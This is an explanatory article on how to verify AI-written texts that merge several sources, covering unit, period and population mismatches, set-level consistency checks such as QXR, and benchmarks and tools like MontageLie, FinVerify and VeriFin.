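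A derived claim has to be checked against its sources together. *WildGraphBench* (2026) counts a statement as needing several sources if no single source supports all of it but the sources together do. *CompareDR* (2026) has a judge give each claim two verdicts, one based only on its original citation and one based on all the evidence. The claim "ChatGPT grew by half" fails on the first verdict if it cites only OpenAI's recap and the Tech.eu article, even if Observador's live blog lets it pass on the second.

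The whole-text check covers what readers infer from several sentences. For example, OpenAI's two subscriber totals each pass a citation check and a joint check, but together they suggest that the number of subscribers doubled.

### What each check can detect

The table assumes that the sources are correct, that the writer copied them correctly and that the checker makes no mistakes.

| Error | Source check | Citation check | Joint check | Whole-text check |
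|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: two people become one | No. Both pages are right. | Rarely. Each sentence matches a page about someone with that name. | Sometimes, but not if support from any page is enough. | Yes, if the checker compares the person described with the person on each page. |
| Period: a weekly count against a monthly one | No. Both counts are right. | Only if the text states the comparison, which neither source contains. | Yes, if the text states the comparison and the sources give the periods. | Yes, even if the figures only stand side by side. |
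| Population: consumer subscribers against all subscribers | No. Both totals are right. | Only if the text states the comparison. | Yes, if the text states the comparison and the sources define the groups. | Yes, even if the totals only stand side by side. |
| Unit: pounds averaged with kilograms | No. Both weights are right. | Yes, because neither source contains the average, but it flags correct averages too. | Yes, if the sources give the units. | Yes, if the checker has the units. |
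| Independence: three copies counted as three sources | Sometimes. A page may name the report it copies. | No. All three pages support the sentence. | Only if the sentence claims independent support. | Yes, if the checker traces each page to its origin. |
| Order: true events in a misleading order | No. The events happened. | Only if a sentence states the wrong order. | Only if a sentence states the wrong order. | Yes, if the checker compares the implied order with the sources. |

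For errors of entity, more evidence can make a claim-by-claim check worse. FActScore passed the merged Dick Hanley biography for this reason, and D-FActScore avoids the problem by using one page per person. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) call the general problem "patchwork aggregation", in which each document supports one part of a claim but the documents don't describe a single coherent situation.

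Noticing that sources share an origin may not be enough either, because the checker also has to account for that origin when it weighs the evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that language models checking medical claims give too much weight to additional evidence from the same trial.

### Consistent in pairs, impossible together

Suppose a model takes three statements about a company scandal from different articles: the audit came before the chief executive's resignation, the resignation came before a police raid, and the raid came before the audit. All three can't be true, but any two can, so a reviewer who compares them in pairs will find no conflict.

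A more common case is probably a total that doesn't match its parts. Here too, any two of the claims "the north office sold 40 cars", "the south office sold 30" and "the two offices sold 80" can be true together, but all three can't.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that for any *N* of three or more, there is a set of *N*(*N* − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. The proof uses graph colouring, but a work schedule illustrates the result. Suppose a factory has three shifts and each of four employees worked one of them. Six reports, one for each pair of employees, state that the two worked different shifts. Any two reports can be true together, but all six would require four different shifts. The same construction works for *N* employees and *N* − 1 shifts.

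In this example, a reviewer could even check every group of five reports and still miss the conflict. If the reviewer leaves out any one of the six reports, the two employees it names can share a shift, so the other five are consistent.

He and colleagues also give an example based on parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. Imagine a shop sign that is either on or off. Nine reports each cover one day and state whether someone switched the sign that day, and a tenth states that the sign ended up as it began. The ten reports can all be true only if the number of switches is even. In symbols, *z* is the state of the sign (0 or 1) and *x* is 1 on a day with a switch and 0 on a day without:

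*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *z*ᵢ ⊕ *x*ᵢ for each day *i*, and *z*ₙ₊₁ = *z*₁

The symbol ⊕ means addition in which 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The claims are consistent if and only if *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *x*ₙ = 0. Changing any one report from "switched" to "not switched" always reverses whether the claims are consistent, so the answer depends on every report. Any nine of the ten reports are consistent with each other, whatever they contain.

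Dividing the claims between reviewers can hide a conflict in the same way. If someone splits an inconsistent set of claims in two, each part may still be consistent, because the conflict can be between claims in different parts. In the scandal example, one reviewer might get the two claims about the resignation and another the claim that the raid came before the audit, and both would approve what they read.

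The risk that no single reviewer sees all the claims in a conflict grows with the number of reviewers. If each claim is assigned at random to one of *m* reviewers, the *k* claims needed to reveal a conflict all go to the same reviewer with probability 1/*m*ᵏ⁻¹. For a three-claim conflict, that is 25% with two reviewers and 1% with ten. Grouping claims by event or company would work better than random assignment, but some conflicts would still involve claims from different groups.

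Testing every possible group of claims isn't practical, because a report with 100 claims has 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four. A reviewer can instead give a model all the claims at once, or search for the small group that causes a conflict, as QXR, a repair method by He and colleagues, does.

The theorem proves that pairwise checks can't guarantee consistency, but neither it nor the experiments show how often these checks fail in practice. In one of the paper's main datasets, every planted contradiction is between two claims, so a perfect pairwise check would have found them all.

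### Consistency without support

A consistent text can still contain synthesis errors, as the Dick Hanley biography does. He et al. warn that consistency "should not be equated with truth". They add that sources may legitimately disagree, and that deleting one side to make a text consistent can remove valid evidence.

Contradictory sources also cause problems for joint checks that use formal logic, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A program that accepted two different employee counts for one factory as premises could therefore "prove" any claim at all. Ansari and Liza (2026) avoid this in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* by testing whether the premises are consistent before accepting a conclusion as supported.

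### True events in a misleading order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) introduced the MontageLie benchmark in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They split 1,303 correct summaries of television episodes and books into events, shuffled the events, and had GPT-4o-mini retell them as if they had happened in the new order. In one example, Mike was violent towards Amy, who left him and later went out with John. The false version puts the evening with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

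The researchers tested whether automatic methods score the correct summaries higher than the misleading ones. The figures below give the probability, in per cent, that a randomly chosen correct summary scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one, so random scoring would give 50. The misleading summaries come in four levels of difficulty, and those at the hardest level change the order least.

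| Method | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, which checks single sentences | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than chance because the shuffling leaves each event unchanged. AlignScore was the best of the earlier methods that check parts of a text separately. GPT-4o-mini was the best whole-text judge, but it misranked more than a third of the pairs.

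DoveScore is the researchers' own method. It also splits a text into facts, but it separates events from descriptions and checks the order of the events:

DoveScore = *α* · *S*ᴱ · *S*ᴼ + (1 − *α*) · *S*ᴰ

Here *α* is the share of the facts that are events, *S*ᴱ is the share of events that the source supports, and *S*ᴰ is the share of descriptions that it supports. The order score, *S*ᴼ, is the share of pairs of correct events that are in the right order. Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptions, all true, but half the pairs of events are in the wrong order. Its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, while its FActScore is 1.

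DoveScore beat the earlier claim-level methods by almost 9 points, but it was only 1 point ahead of GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text, and slightly behind it at the hardest level. The benchmark suits DoveScore unusually well, since the researchers used the same measure of disorder to shuffle the events and to score their order. A method built for event order would not detect that two subscriber counts cover different groups.

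Each story in MontageLie comes from one source, so the benchmark tests how well a checker follows relations between facts, not how well it compares documents. The models tested are old, and scores for newer judges don't appear to have been published. Current models would probably do better, but FActScore's result depends less on the model, because even a perfect model can't detect a wrong order by checking events one at a time.

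### What readers infer

Readers often infer an order or a cause that no sentence states. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Most people will infer that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading, although both parts are true and a logical check would accept it.

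They suggest having a language model list the inferences that readers are likely to make, then checking those against the evidence too. For the two subscriber totals, the list should include "the number of subscribers doubled", which a joint check could reject. They haven't tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that the model may list irrelevant inferences. Checking inferences that no reader would make will raise false alarms.

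Logical checks work better when the claim is about arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with companies' filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92. Such a system can confirm a growth rate, but it can detect that the figures behind the rate cover different products only if its data specify what each figure covers.

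Missing qualifiers are also hard to catch, because nothing in the text is false. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that missing background was the main reason factually correct news previews misled readers, and that adding a little of it often prevented the wrong inference. But models are poor at detecting omissions. In an early test in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), one way of scoring a model's verdicts detected 46.9% of clinical notes with a missing fact. On 131 new cases, it detected only 22.9% and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the complete notes.

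### When splitting claims helps

The evidence on whether checkers should stop splitting texts into claims is more mixed than those results might suggest. The effect of splitting depends on what the checker splits and what it does with the pieces.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared judges that split the answer into claims, read it whole, or split the reference answer into claims and looked for each one in the answer. On a set of questions with several correct answers, GPT-4.1 recognized 87% of incomplete answers when it split the reference, about 47% when it read the answer whole, and 16% when it split the answer, which gave it no list of what the answer should contain.

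The test favours splitting the reference, because each incomplete answer was half of a correct one. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by a looser standard, splitting the answer did better than reading it whole. It was also at least as good at spotting common misconceptions. Splitting the answer seems to make false statements easier to catch and omissions harder.

A checker could split the sources of a merged answer into facts and check whether the answer includes their qualifiers. But a short answer can't include every fact from ten documents, so the checker would still have to decide which qualifiers affect the conclusion.

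The evidence given for each part of a claim matters too. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators labelled each smaller claim as true, false or unverified and marked the passages that supported the label. Qwen3-14B then judged the whole claims, and its performance was measured by F1 score, averaged over true and false claims.

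| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| The parts with correct labels, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| The parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| The parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| The parts with labels from a model, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| The parts with labels from a model, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

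Splitting helped most when people had chosen the evidence and labelled the parts. An ordinary system has neither advantage, and the row closest to that situation, the last one, scores well below the unsplit claim. The runs with labels from a model seem to have used a smaller test set, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the others. The correct labels reveal much of the answer, so 0.627 is an upper limit for this model rather than a realistic target.

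How a claim is split can matter just as much. Dey and Collomosse had models divide claims by who, what, when, where, why and how. On a set of short factual claims, this lowered the accuracy of one model, Gemma2-9B, from 88.7% to 61.1%. Adding a step in which the model compared the evidence with the full claim raised its accuracy to 78.7%. Across the cases where splitting had lowered accuracy, this step recovered about half of the loss.

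Splitting the same claims into atomic facts did not cause this damage, and Gemma2-9B's accuracy rose to 93.3%. The main problem was therefore the fixed list of questions. Short claims often don't answer all six questions, and a fragment such as "in 2019" means little without the rest of the sentence.

Models can also learn to split claims better. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained for the task led to an overall F1 score of 71.75%, compared with 71.07% for a model with 405 billion parameters that was not. *VetScore* (2026) found splitting problems in 11 of 120 passages inspected from answers to veterinary questions, and correcting them barely changed the scores.

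Even accurate splitting loses any relation that no single claim contains, such as two facts being about the same man. *SoK* found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

### Strict checks and sound inferences

Claim-by-claim checks can be useful despite these limits. A checker that accepts only what the cited source states will flag a derived claim such as "ChatGPT grew by half", so it can catch a synthesis error without identifying its cause. But it will also flag growth rates calculated correctly from comparable figures.

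Both effects appear in work that grew out of Ought, a non-profit that studied how people could supervise difficult work by dividing it into small tasks. Its spin-off Elicit makes a research assistant for academic papers. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) had models summarize eight abstracts and cite them. Another model then checked each sentence against only the abstracts that sentence cited.

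The method caught several real synthesis errors. Some summaries implied that two independent findings were linked, and others credited two papers with a claim that only one supported. But the checker also flagged a sentence that drew a broader lesson from a study of immigration and hospital waiting times, with a note that the lesson "may be a reasonable inference". The researchers inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with all the "supported" ones but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones.

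On a benchmark of summaries with planted errors, ChatGPT was right 71.2% of the time when it checked each claim in a separate prompt, compared with 63.3% when it checked them all in one. Letting GPT-4 revise its summaries after the check also lowered the number of flagged sentences from 1.26 to 0.69 per summary. Some of those revisions may have introduced errors, because if a third of the flags were wrong, the model was sometimes told to change a correct sentence. Elicit's *Factored Verification*, a post about the same work, explains that the model leaves a summary unchanged when the check finds no errors, to avoid "correcting" true statements, but this doesn't protect a true statement that the check flags by mistake.

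Ansari and Liza show how many sound inferences a strict check can reject. They examined logic puzzles whose solutions people had written out step by step, listing the premises behind each step. For example, "the LG34 is cheaper than its original price" follows from "all the monitors in the lab are discounted" and "the LG34 is in the lab", but from neither alone. A solver who lists only one of these premises has reached a correct conclusion but given incomplete support for it.

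Of the 230 steps that didn't follow from their listed premises, 191 (83%) did follow from all the premises of the puzzle. The remaining 39 included 21 errors of human reasoning, and the rest came from translating the steps into logic or from the dataset. Faulty reasoning therefore accounted for about 9% of the failures. The other flags are still useful because a reader can't verify a step with missing premises, but the remedy is to add a citation and keep the claim. The proportions may be quite different for news or medicine, where no one has a complete list of premises.

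### Making the combination a task of its own

Advocates of dividing oversight into small tasks can reply that these checks fail only because nobody is assigned to check how the claims are combined. For "ChatGPT grew by half", one reviewer could establish which product each figure covers, another which period, and a third whether the growth rate follows. The third reviewer needs only the two figures and their labels, so nobody has to read every source in full.

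The same reply works for some conflicts that no pair reveals. A reviewer can derive "A before C" from "A before B" and "B before C" and pass it on. The next reviewer can then see that it contradicts "C before A". For the shop sign, each reviewer can tell the next whether the number of switches so far is odd or even. The theorem about pairs applies to reviewers who judge separate pairs and report only whether each is consistent, so it doesn't rule out this approach. DoveScore offers some support for the approach, because it makes event order a separate task and did slightly better than the same model reading the whole text.

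Someone still has to decide which claims to check against each other. If a report gives the February subscriber total on page 3 and the December total on page 40, each reviewer may do their own task perfectly without anyone being assigned to compare the two. A reviewer who is assigned to compare them also needs to know which plans each total covers.

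## How to check the combination itself

A reviewer can check in six steps how a text combines its sources. The order matters because the reviewer can't recalculate a total without knowing which currency each figure is in, or weigh conflicting claims without knowing which sources copied each other.

| Step | Cost | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| List the derived claims | One reading of the text | Flag numbers that appear in no source; a model can propose other derived claims |
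| Fill in a comparability table | The most work, since someone has to open the source of each figure | Propose the entries and compare them, but a person should check the labels |
| Recalculate | Very little once the table is full | All of the arithmetic |
| Trace evidence roots | Unpredictable, since the origin may be one click away or impossible to find | Find near-identical copies, but few rewritten ones |
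| Test the claims as a set | Tens of model calls for each conflict | Most of it, with a judge that makes mistakes |
| Read the whole for what it implies | One slow reading by someone who knows the subject | List likely inferences for a person to consider |

This section uses an invented example throughout, but its errors are common. Source 1 gives company A's revenue as 40 million euros for the year to June 2025. Source 2 gives company B's revenue as 60 million dollars for calendar 2025. Source 3 gives A's headcount as 500. A model reads all three correctly and writes, "Combined 2025 revenue was 100 million, or 200,000 per employee."

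### Listing the derived claims

The reviewer starts by marking every statement that no single source contains. An automated search of the sources for each number in the text finds some of these statements. Neither 100 million nor 200,000 appears in any of the three sources, so both are derived. The search misses derived claims without a number, such as "B is the larger company", and derived numbers that happen to match an unrelated figure.

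Writing out the calculation behind each derived number can reveal unstated assumptions. The model must have divided 100 million by 500 to get 200,000, which assumes that 500 people earned the revenue of both companies.

### Filling in the comparability table

Each figure behind a derived claim gets a row. The reviewer fills it in from the source, not from the model's text.

| Figure | Source | Entity | Period | Population | Unit | Method |
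|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 1 | Company A | July 2024 to June 2025 | A's sales | Euros | Not stated |
| 60 million | 2 | Company B | January to December 2025 | B's sales | Dollars | Not stated |
| 500 | 3 | Company A | Date not stated | A's employees only | People | Not stated (may count full-time posts) |

The table shows three faults in the model's sentence. The currencies differ, so 40 and 60 can't be added without conversion. The periods also differ, as the two years share only January to June 2025 and half of A's year fell in 2024. The 500 employees all work for A, so dividing the two companies' combined revenue by 500 leaves out B's employees.

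Missing entries also matter. If A hired many people in late 2025 and source 3's headcount of 500 is from December, that headcount is a poor match for revenue that A earned by June.

A report with 40 figures needs 240 entries, and the information for an important entry may be in a footnote thirty pages from the figure. The reviewer can save time by including only figures used to derive other claims.

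*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates a version of this table for answers about company finances. A language model records each number's period, unit, scale, entity and accounting basis, with a word-for-word quotation from the evidence. Software discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the evidence or doesn't contain the number. Fixed rules then compare the labels. The system rejects an answer if it can prove a mismatch and abstains if evidence is missing. Other rules cover publication dates, arithmetic and formulas, and an answer has to pass every check that applies.

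The quotation check stops the model from inventing support, but it can't show that the labels are right. A model could quote the sentence about A's revenue correctly and still mislabel the period as "calendar 2025". Guan and colleagues acknowledge this problem but didn't measure how often it occurs.

In a test on 357 answers from financial agents, 190 of them wrong, FinVerify accepted 21 of the wrong answers, while a language model acting as judge accepted 120. But FinVerify accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, rejecting 65 and abstaining on 33. A person would still have to look at about three-quarters of the answers, the ones FinVerify didn't accept, and almost a quarter of the answers it did accept were wrong.

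Even the advantage over the judge may be smaller than it looks. FinVerify could read tables from company filings that the judge didn't receive, and its developers based its rules on the same 190 errors. They also don't report how much the comparability rules contributed.

### Recalculating

Once the table is filled in, the reviewer can convert A's revenue to dollars. At an assumed rate of 1.10 dollars per euro, it is 40 × 1.10 = 44 million dollars, or 88,000 dollars for each of A's 500 employees. The two companies' combined revenue is 104 million dollars, but this sum still covers two different years. If A publishes half-year results, the reviewer can use them to calculate its revenue for calendar 2025.

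No calculation can give revenue per employee for both companies together, because none of the sources gives B's number of employees. Correcting only the currency would produce $104 million ÷ 500 = $208,000 per employee, which would be right only if B had no employees.

The reviewer should also try other exchange rates. The sum is 102 million dollars at 1.05 dollars per euro and 106 million at 1.15, so the choice of rate matters much less here than the missing employees.

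Recalculating without the table would have found no error, because 40 plus 60 is 100, and 100 million divided by 500 is 200,000. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) measured how often financial agents make this kind of error. It checked separately whether a number's digits and arithmetic match the source and whether the number refers to the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope. For example, when asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in a filing, but it covers only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

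Of the claims that failed any check, 67.5% to 81.8% had passed the check of digits and arithmetic but had the wrong meaning. The three agents used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the problem isn't confined to old models. These percentages are shares of the failures, not of all numbers, and the questions contain deliberate traps, such as a form whose unit changed from thousands of dollars to dollars in January 2023. Missing evidence also explains some of the errors. In a separate trial, the search tool returned every passage needed for only 57% of the questions.

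Plain arithmetic mistakes seem rare by comparison. Guan and colleagues had a language model sort their 190 wrong answers by main cause, and it attributed only two to arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. Nobody checked the sorting, but the count is so low that recalculation alone would probably have caught few of the errors.

### Proving the arithmetic

A stricter kind of recalculation works out the correct answer without relying on the one under test. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) does this with the machine-readable tags in US company filings, which give each number's concept, period and unit. For a question about Apple's operating expenses in fiscal 2025, for example, the system looks up the filing's definition of the total, which is research and development plus selling, general and administrative costs. It then adds the two filed values, $34,550 million and $27,601 million,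 to get $62,151 million.

A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of equations can all hold, then compares this result with the model's answer *v*:

*xᵢ* = filed value of input *i*, *v̂* = *f*(*x*), |*v̂* − *v*| ≤ *τ*

Here *f* is the formula and *τ* allows for rounding. VeriFin accepts the answer if all the conditions can hold, rejects it if they can't, and abstains if it can't establish an input or the formula.

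Hall and colleagues tested this on 600 questions about company accounts. When Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them, VeriFin accepted none of the 92 incorrect answers, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92 of them. (The survey *SoK* mistakenly gives the number of questions, 600, as the number of incorrect claims.) VeriFin also rejected 46 correct answers and abstained on seven questions. On the same answers, FinVerify accepted one incorrect answer and rejected 17 correct ones.

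Such a check adds less when the model is better. GPT-5.5 got at most three of the 600 questions wrong. VeriFin accepted none of the wrong answers but also rejected 37 correct ones, so more than nine in ten of its rejections were mistaken.

VeriFin rejected some correct answers because it made the kind of error it was meant to catch. In one case, it compared an answer for fiscal 2025 with data for fiscal 2026.

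A solver checks only the formula it receives. If someone translates the sentence about A and B as *x* + *y* = 100, with *x* = 40 and *y* = 60, the solver will confirm it. *SoK* calls such a result a "confidently wrong certificate" and considers it worse than no certificate because it survives closer scrutiny. VeriFin's tags would normally reveal a difference in currency, but most sources, such as news articles, have no tags. VeriFin also limits each check to one filing, so these results don't show how well it would handle a sum across two companies.

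### Tracing evidence roots

Suppose two news articles give A's workforce as 600, while a third source gives 500. If both articles took their number from the same press release, each figure has only one original source.

The small judge model that Zhao and colleagues trained can look for sources that share an origin, but a reviewer may still have to follow links and attributions from a rewritten article back to the original. To limit this work, the reviewer can trace only claims that sources dispute or that the combined text presents as confirmed by several sources.

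Anyone merging sources has to identify copied reports before testing the claims for consistency. Given one report of 500 and two of 600, a method that resolves conflicts by deleting as few claims as possible would delete the report of 500, even if the reports of 600 were copies.

### Testing the claims as a set

He and colleagues designed QXR to find the claims behind a conflict and remove as few of them as possible. Suppose a profile of A and B contains eight claims, three of which can't all be true: A's revenue was 44 million dollars, B's was 60 million, and together they made 100 million. QXR works as follows:

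1. It asks a judge, which is a language model, whether all eight claims can be true together. If the judge finds no conflict, QXR stops.
2. It looks for a smallest conflicting group by setting some claims aside and asking about the rest. If the rest still conflict, the claims set aside stay out. If the conflict disappears, at least one of them is part of it, so QXR puts them back and sets aside smaller parts. It ends with the three claims about revenue, because any two of them can be true together.
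3. It deletes as few claims as possible while making sure that each conflicting group it has found loses at least one.
4. It asks the judge about the remaining claims and repeats the process until the judge finds no conflict.

Deleting as few claims as possible matters when conflicts overlap. If claim P contradicts both Q and R, this rule deletes P, because keeping it would mean deleting two claims. The rule preserves more of the text but can delete a true claim, since P may be a correction and Q and R two versions of the old error. In the revenue example, QXR could delete B's correct revenue and keep the wrong total.

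A reviewer should therefore use QXR to locate a conflict, then use the comparability table to help decide which claim is wrong. Of the three claims here, the total is the most likely to be wrong because it is the only one that no source contains. He and colleagues suggest a version that gives priority to deleting less reliable claims, but they haven't tested it.

The number of questions for the judge grows roughly with *k* log *N*, where *k* is the number of claims in the conflict and *N* is the number in the whole set. For a conflict between three of 100 claims, that is 3 × log₂ 100, or about 20, though the real number may be a few times higher. Comparing the 100 claims in pairs would take 4,950 questions and could still miss the conflict, as the factory shifts example showed.

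The researchers tested QXR on sets of around 30 claims. For comparison, they gave each model all the claims in one prompt and asked for the largest consistent subset. They used claims based on small edits to Wikipedia (VitaminC), simpler factual claims with evidence (FEVER), and search results that give conflicting answers (RAMDocs). In the table, precision is the percentage of kept claims that belonged in the consistent set, and recall is the percentage of that set that the method kept.

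| Judge and data | Precision, one prompt | Precision, QXR | Recall, one prompt | Recall, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, VitaminC | 65.4 | 98.5 | 57.4 | 96.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, VitaminC | 99.7 | 97.5 | 61.7 | 95.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, VitaminC | 98.4 | 95.6 | 92.6 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, FEVER | 99.5 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, RAMDocs | 85.2 | 85.4 | 83.9 | 99.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, RAMDocs | 96.2 | 88.7 | 81.4 | 85.4 |

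With one prompt, the models usually removed the contradictions but also deleted many sound claims. QXR had the higher F1 score in 17 of the 19 combinations of judge and data, all except Opus 4.6 on FEVER and Sonnet 4.5 on RAMDocs. Precision usually fell slightly, so a few more contradictory claims stayed in the text.

Opus 4.6 had low precision with one prompt on VitaminC, where every other model scored above 95%, so part of its large gain may come from that unusually bad result. The scoring also accepts any smallest repair, so a method that deletes the true half of a contradiction scores as well as one that deletes the false half.

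QXR depends on its judge throughout. If the judge misses a conflict, the conflict stays in the text, and if it reports one that isn't there, QXR deletes a sound claim. He and colleagues prove that the remaining claims are consistent only if the judge never errs. In the experiments, QXR asked the judge each question once and didn't take a vote among several answers.

Before testing the claims, the reviewer should add the units, periods and populations from the comparability table to them. Without these details, a judge that reads "A, 40 million; B, 60 million; together, 100 million" will find no conflict, even if the figures aren't comparable.

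### Reading the whole for what it implies

Chan and colleagues give another example of a logically sound statement that misleads readers. If a source reports a 10% rise in tariffs for France, it follows that tariffs will rise for France or some other European countries. But a reader of that sentence will think other countries may be affected, and the source contains no evidence of that.

In the revenue example, readers may take the word "combined" to mean that A and B have merged. A merged company would not count sales between its two parts as revenue, so if A sold B goods worth 10 million dollars, the figure would be 94 million, not 104 million. "The two companies' revenues add up to about 104 million dollars" is less likely to mislead, provided the text also gives the exchange rate and the two periods.

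Some inferences are safe enough to leave alone. Readers who see 44 million dollars for A and 60 million for B will conclude that B is the larger company by revenue. The two figures cover different periods, but the periods overlap by six months. If A's sales were spread evenly over its year, its sales in the second half of 2025 would have to be more than 70% higher than a year earlier to change the ranking.

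Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model list such inferences, then scoring each claim by the share that the evidence supports. That score could hide a serious problem, since a claim with nine harmless inferences and one damaging falsehood would get 90%. Looking at each unsupported inference separately is better.

### What experts notice

Even people who know the sources well overlook errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center asked a language model about papers they had written. They first commented freely on the answers, then went through a list of 34 questions based on known types of error. The table shows how many experts reported each type.

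| Type of error | Unaided | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Invented details in citations | 1 | 8 |
| Right in outline, wrong in detail | 8 | 2 |
| Papers discussed separately instead of together | 8 | 1 |
| Information attributed to the wrong paper | 3 | 2 |
| Information not connected to the correct document | 2 | 1 |
| Confusion about the order of events | 0 | 0 |

The list helped most with invented citations, which are easy to look up once someone thinks to do so, and much less with errors in combining papers. Eight experts found invented citations, though the paper's text names only five of them. The numbers in the last column may be low partly because the experts had reported many of the problems before they saw the list.

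The zeros for the order of events are hard to interpret. Nobody counted the errors independently, so the experts may have missed them or there may have been none. Only three of each expert's twelve questions covered several papers, which left few chances for such errors. The answers came from Mixtral, an old open model, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models make these mistakes.

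The experts found the list tiring, so a reviewer checking a merged text could drop the questions about wordiness and notation and apply the rest only to derived claims. Martin-Boyle and colleagues expect that software can take over checking citations and page numbers, but that people who understand the subject will still have to check for synthesis errors. That seems right for conflicting theories or methods, but a reviewer doesn't need subject expertise to notice that one figure is in euros and another in dollars.

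### When researchers check

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use language models for tasks they had already planned. The participants thought aloud for half an hour and learned only afterwards that the study was about verification.

Six participants postponed checking until they needed the information for their own work, such as a paper or thesis. Participants tended to check when an answer contradicted what they knew, and to skip checks when it looked familiar or a detail seemed unimportant. One noticed that a summary named GPT-4 where the paper had used GPT-4V, a different version, but accepted it because "it amounts to the same thing". The mistake may have been harmless there, but it would matter to anyone who later compared results for the two versions.

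Another participant suspected a model had invented a quotation, then found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant accepted the quotation as correct and didn't check the next two quotations. But finding both halves didn't show that the authors had joined them.

Some participants checked how a model had combined information or calculated a result. One noticed that a model's version of a paper's list no longer matched the structure of the original, and realized that the model had merged two items. Another distrusted ChatGPT's arithmetic and recalculated an example in a programming tool.

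In a study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, most participants checked an answer by opening the cited source, asking the model again or searching elsewhere. None of the main strategies they list involves comparing one source with another. Some participants compared the answers of several models, but two models that read the same web page can repeat the same error.

The sample is small, and thinking aloud may have made people more careful than usual. The researchers also couldn't observe quick, unspoken decisions not to check, so the study probably understates how often people skip verification.

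### Trusting the model's own account

When asked, a model can usually produce an explanation of how it reached a merged figure. The explanation is useful as a list of things to check, but it isn't evidence that the figure is right. Suppose the explanation is that the model added 40 million and 60 million and divided by 500. This describes the calculation accurately, but the calculation is wrong, and the reviewer still needs the sources to find out that the 500 people all work for A. If the explanation instead includes first converting the euros at 1.10, recalculating shows that it is false, because the total would then be 104 million, not 100 million.

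The conclusion can also be wrong when the working is right. Guan and colleagues describe an agent that was asked how lower rates would affect Citibank's pension expense. It calculated −27 + 21 = −6 but reported a $6 million increase. A reviewer who sees the working can catch this error immediately.

In another case, an agent calculated what share of Caterpillar's revenue came from one segment. It had found two possible denominators and chose total revenue, which gave 19.1%. The correct denominator was the combined revenue of all the segments that Caterpillar reports separately, which gave 17.5%. Rerunning the agent's calculation would not reveal the error, because it would produce 19.1% again.

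Repeating a model's calculation shows only that the model carried out the steps it described. To check the result independently, a reader takes the inputs from the sources and chooses the formula before looking at the model's answer. Once the comparability table is filled in, checking a sum or a growth rate this way takes little longer than reading the model's explanation.

Asking the model to recheck its answer is a poor substitute for recalculating it. When Hall and colleagues returned wrong answers to Qwen3-30B with a general request to revise the calculation, it corrected 6.5% of them. When the request included the filed values and the condition that the answer violated, it corrected 46.3% on the first attempt. The comparison is rough because the two requests covered different sets of answers, but a reviewer who finds an error should probably tell the model which figures don't fit, then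 recalculate the revised answer too.
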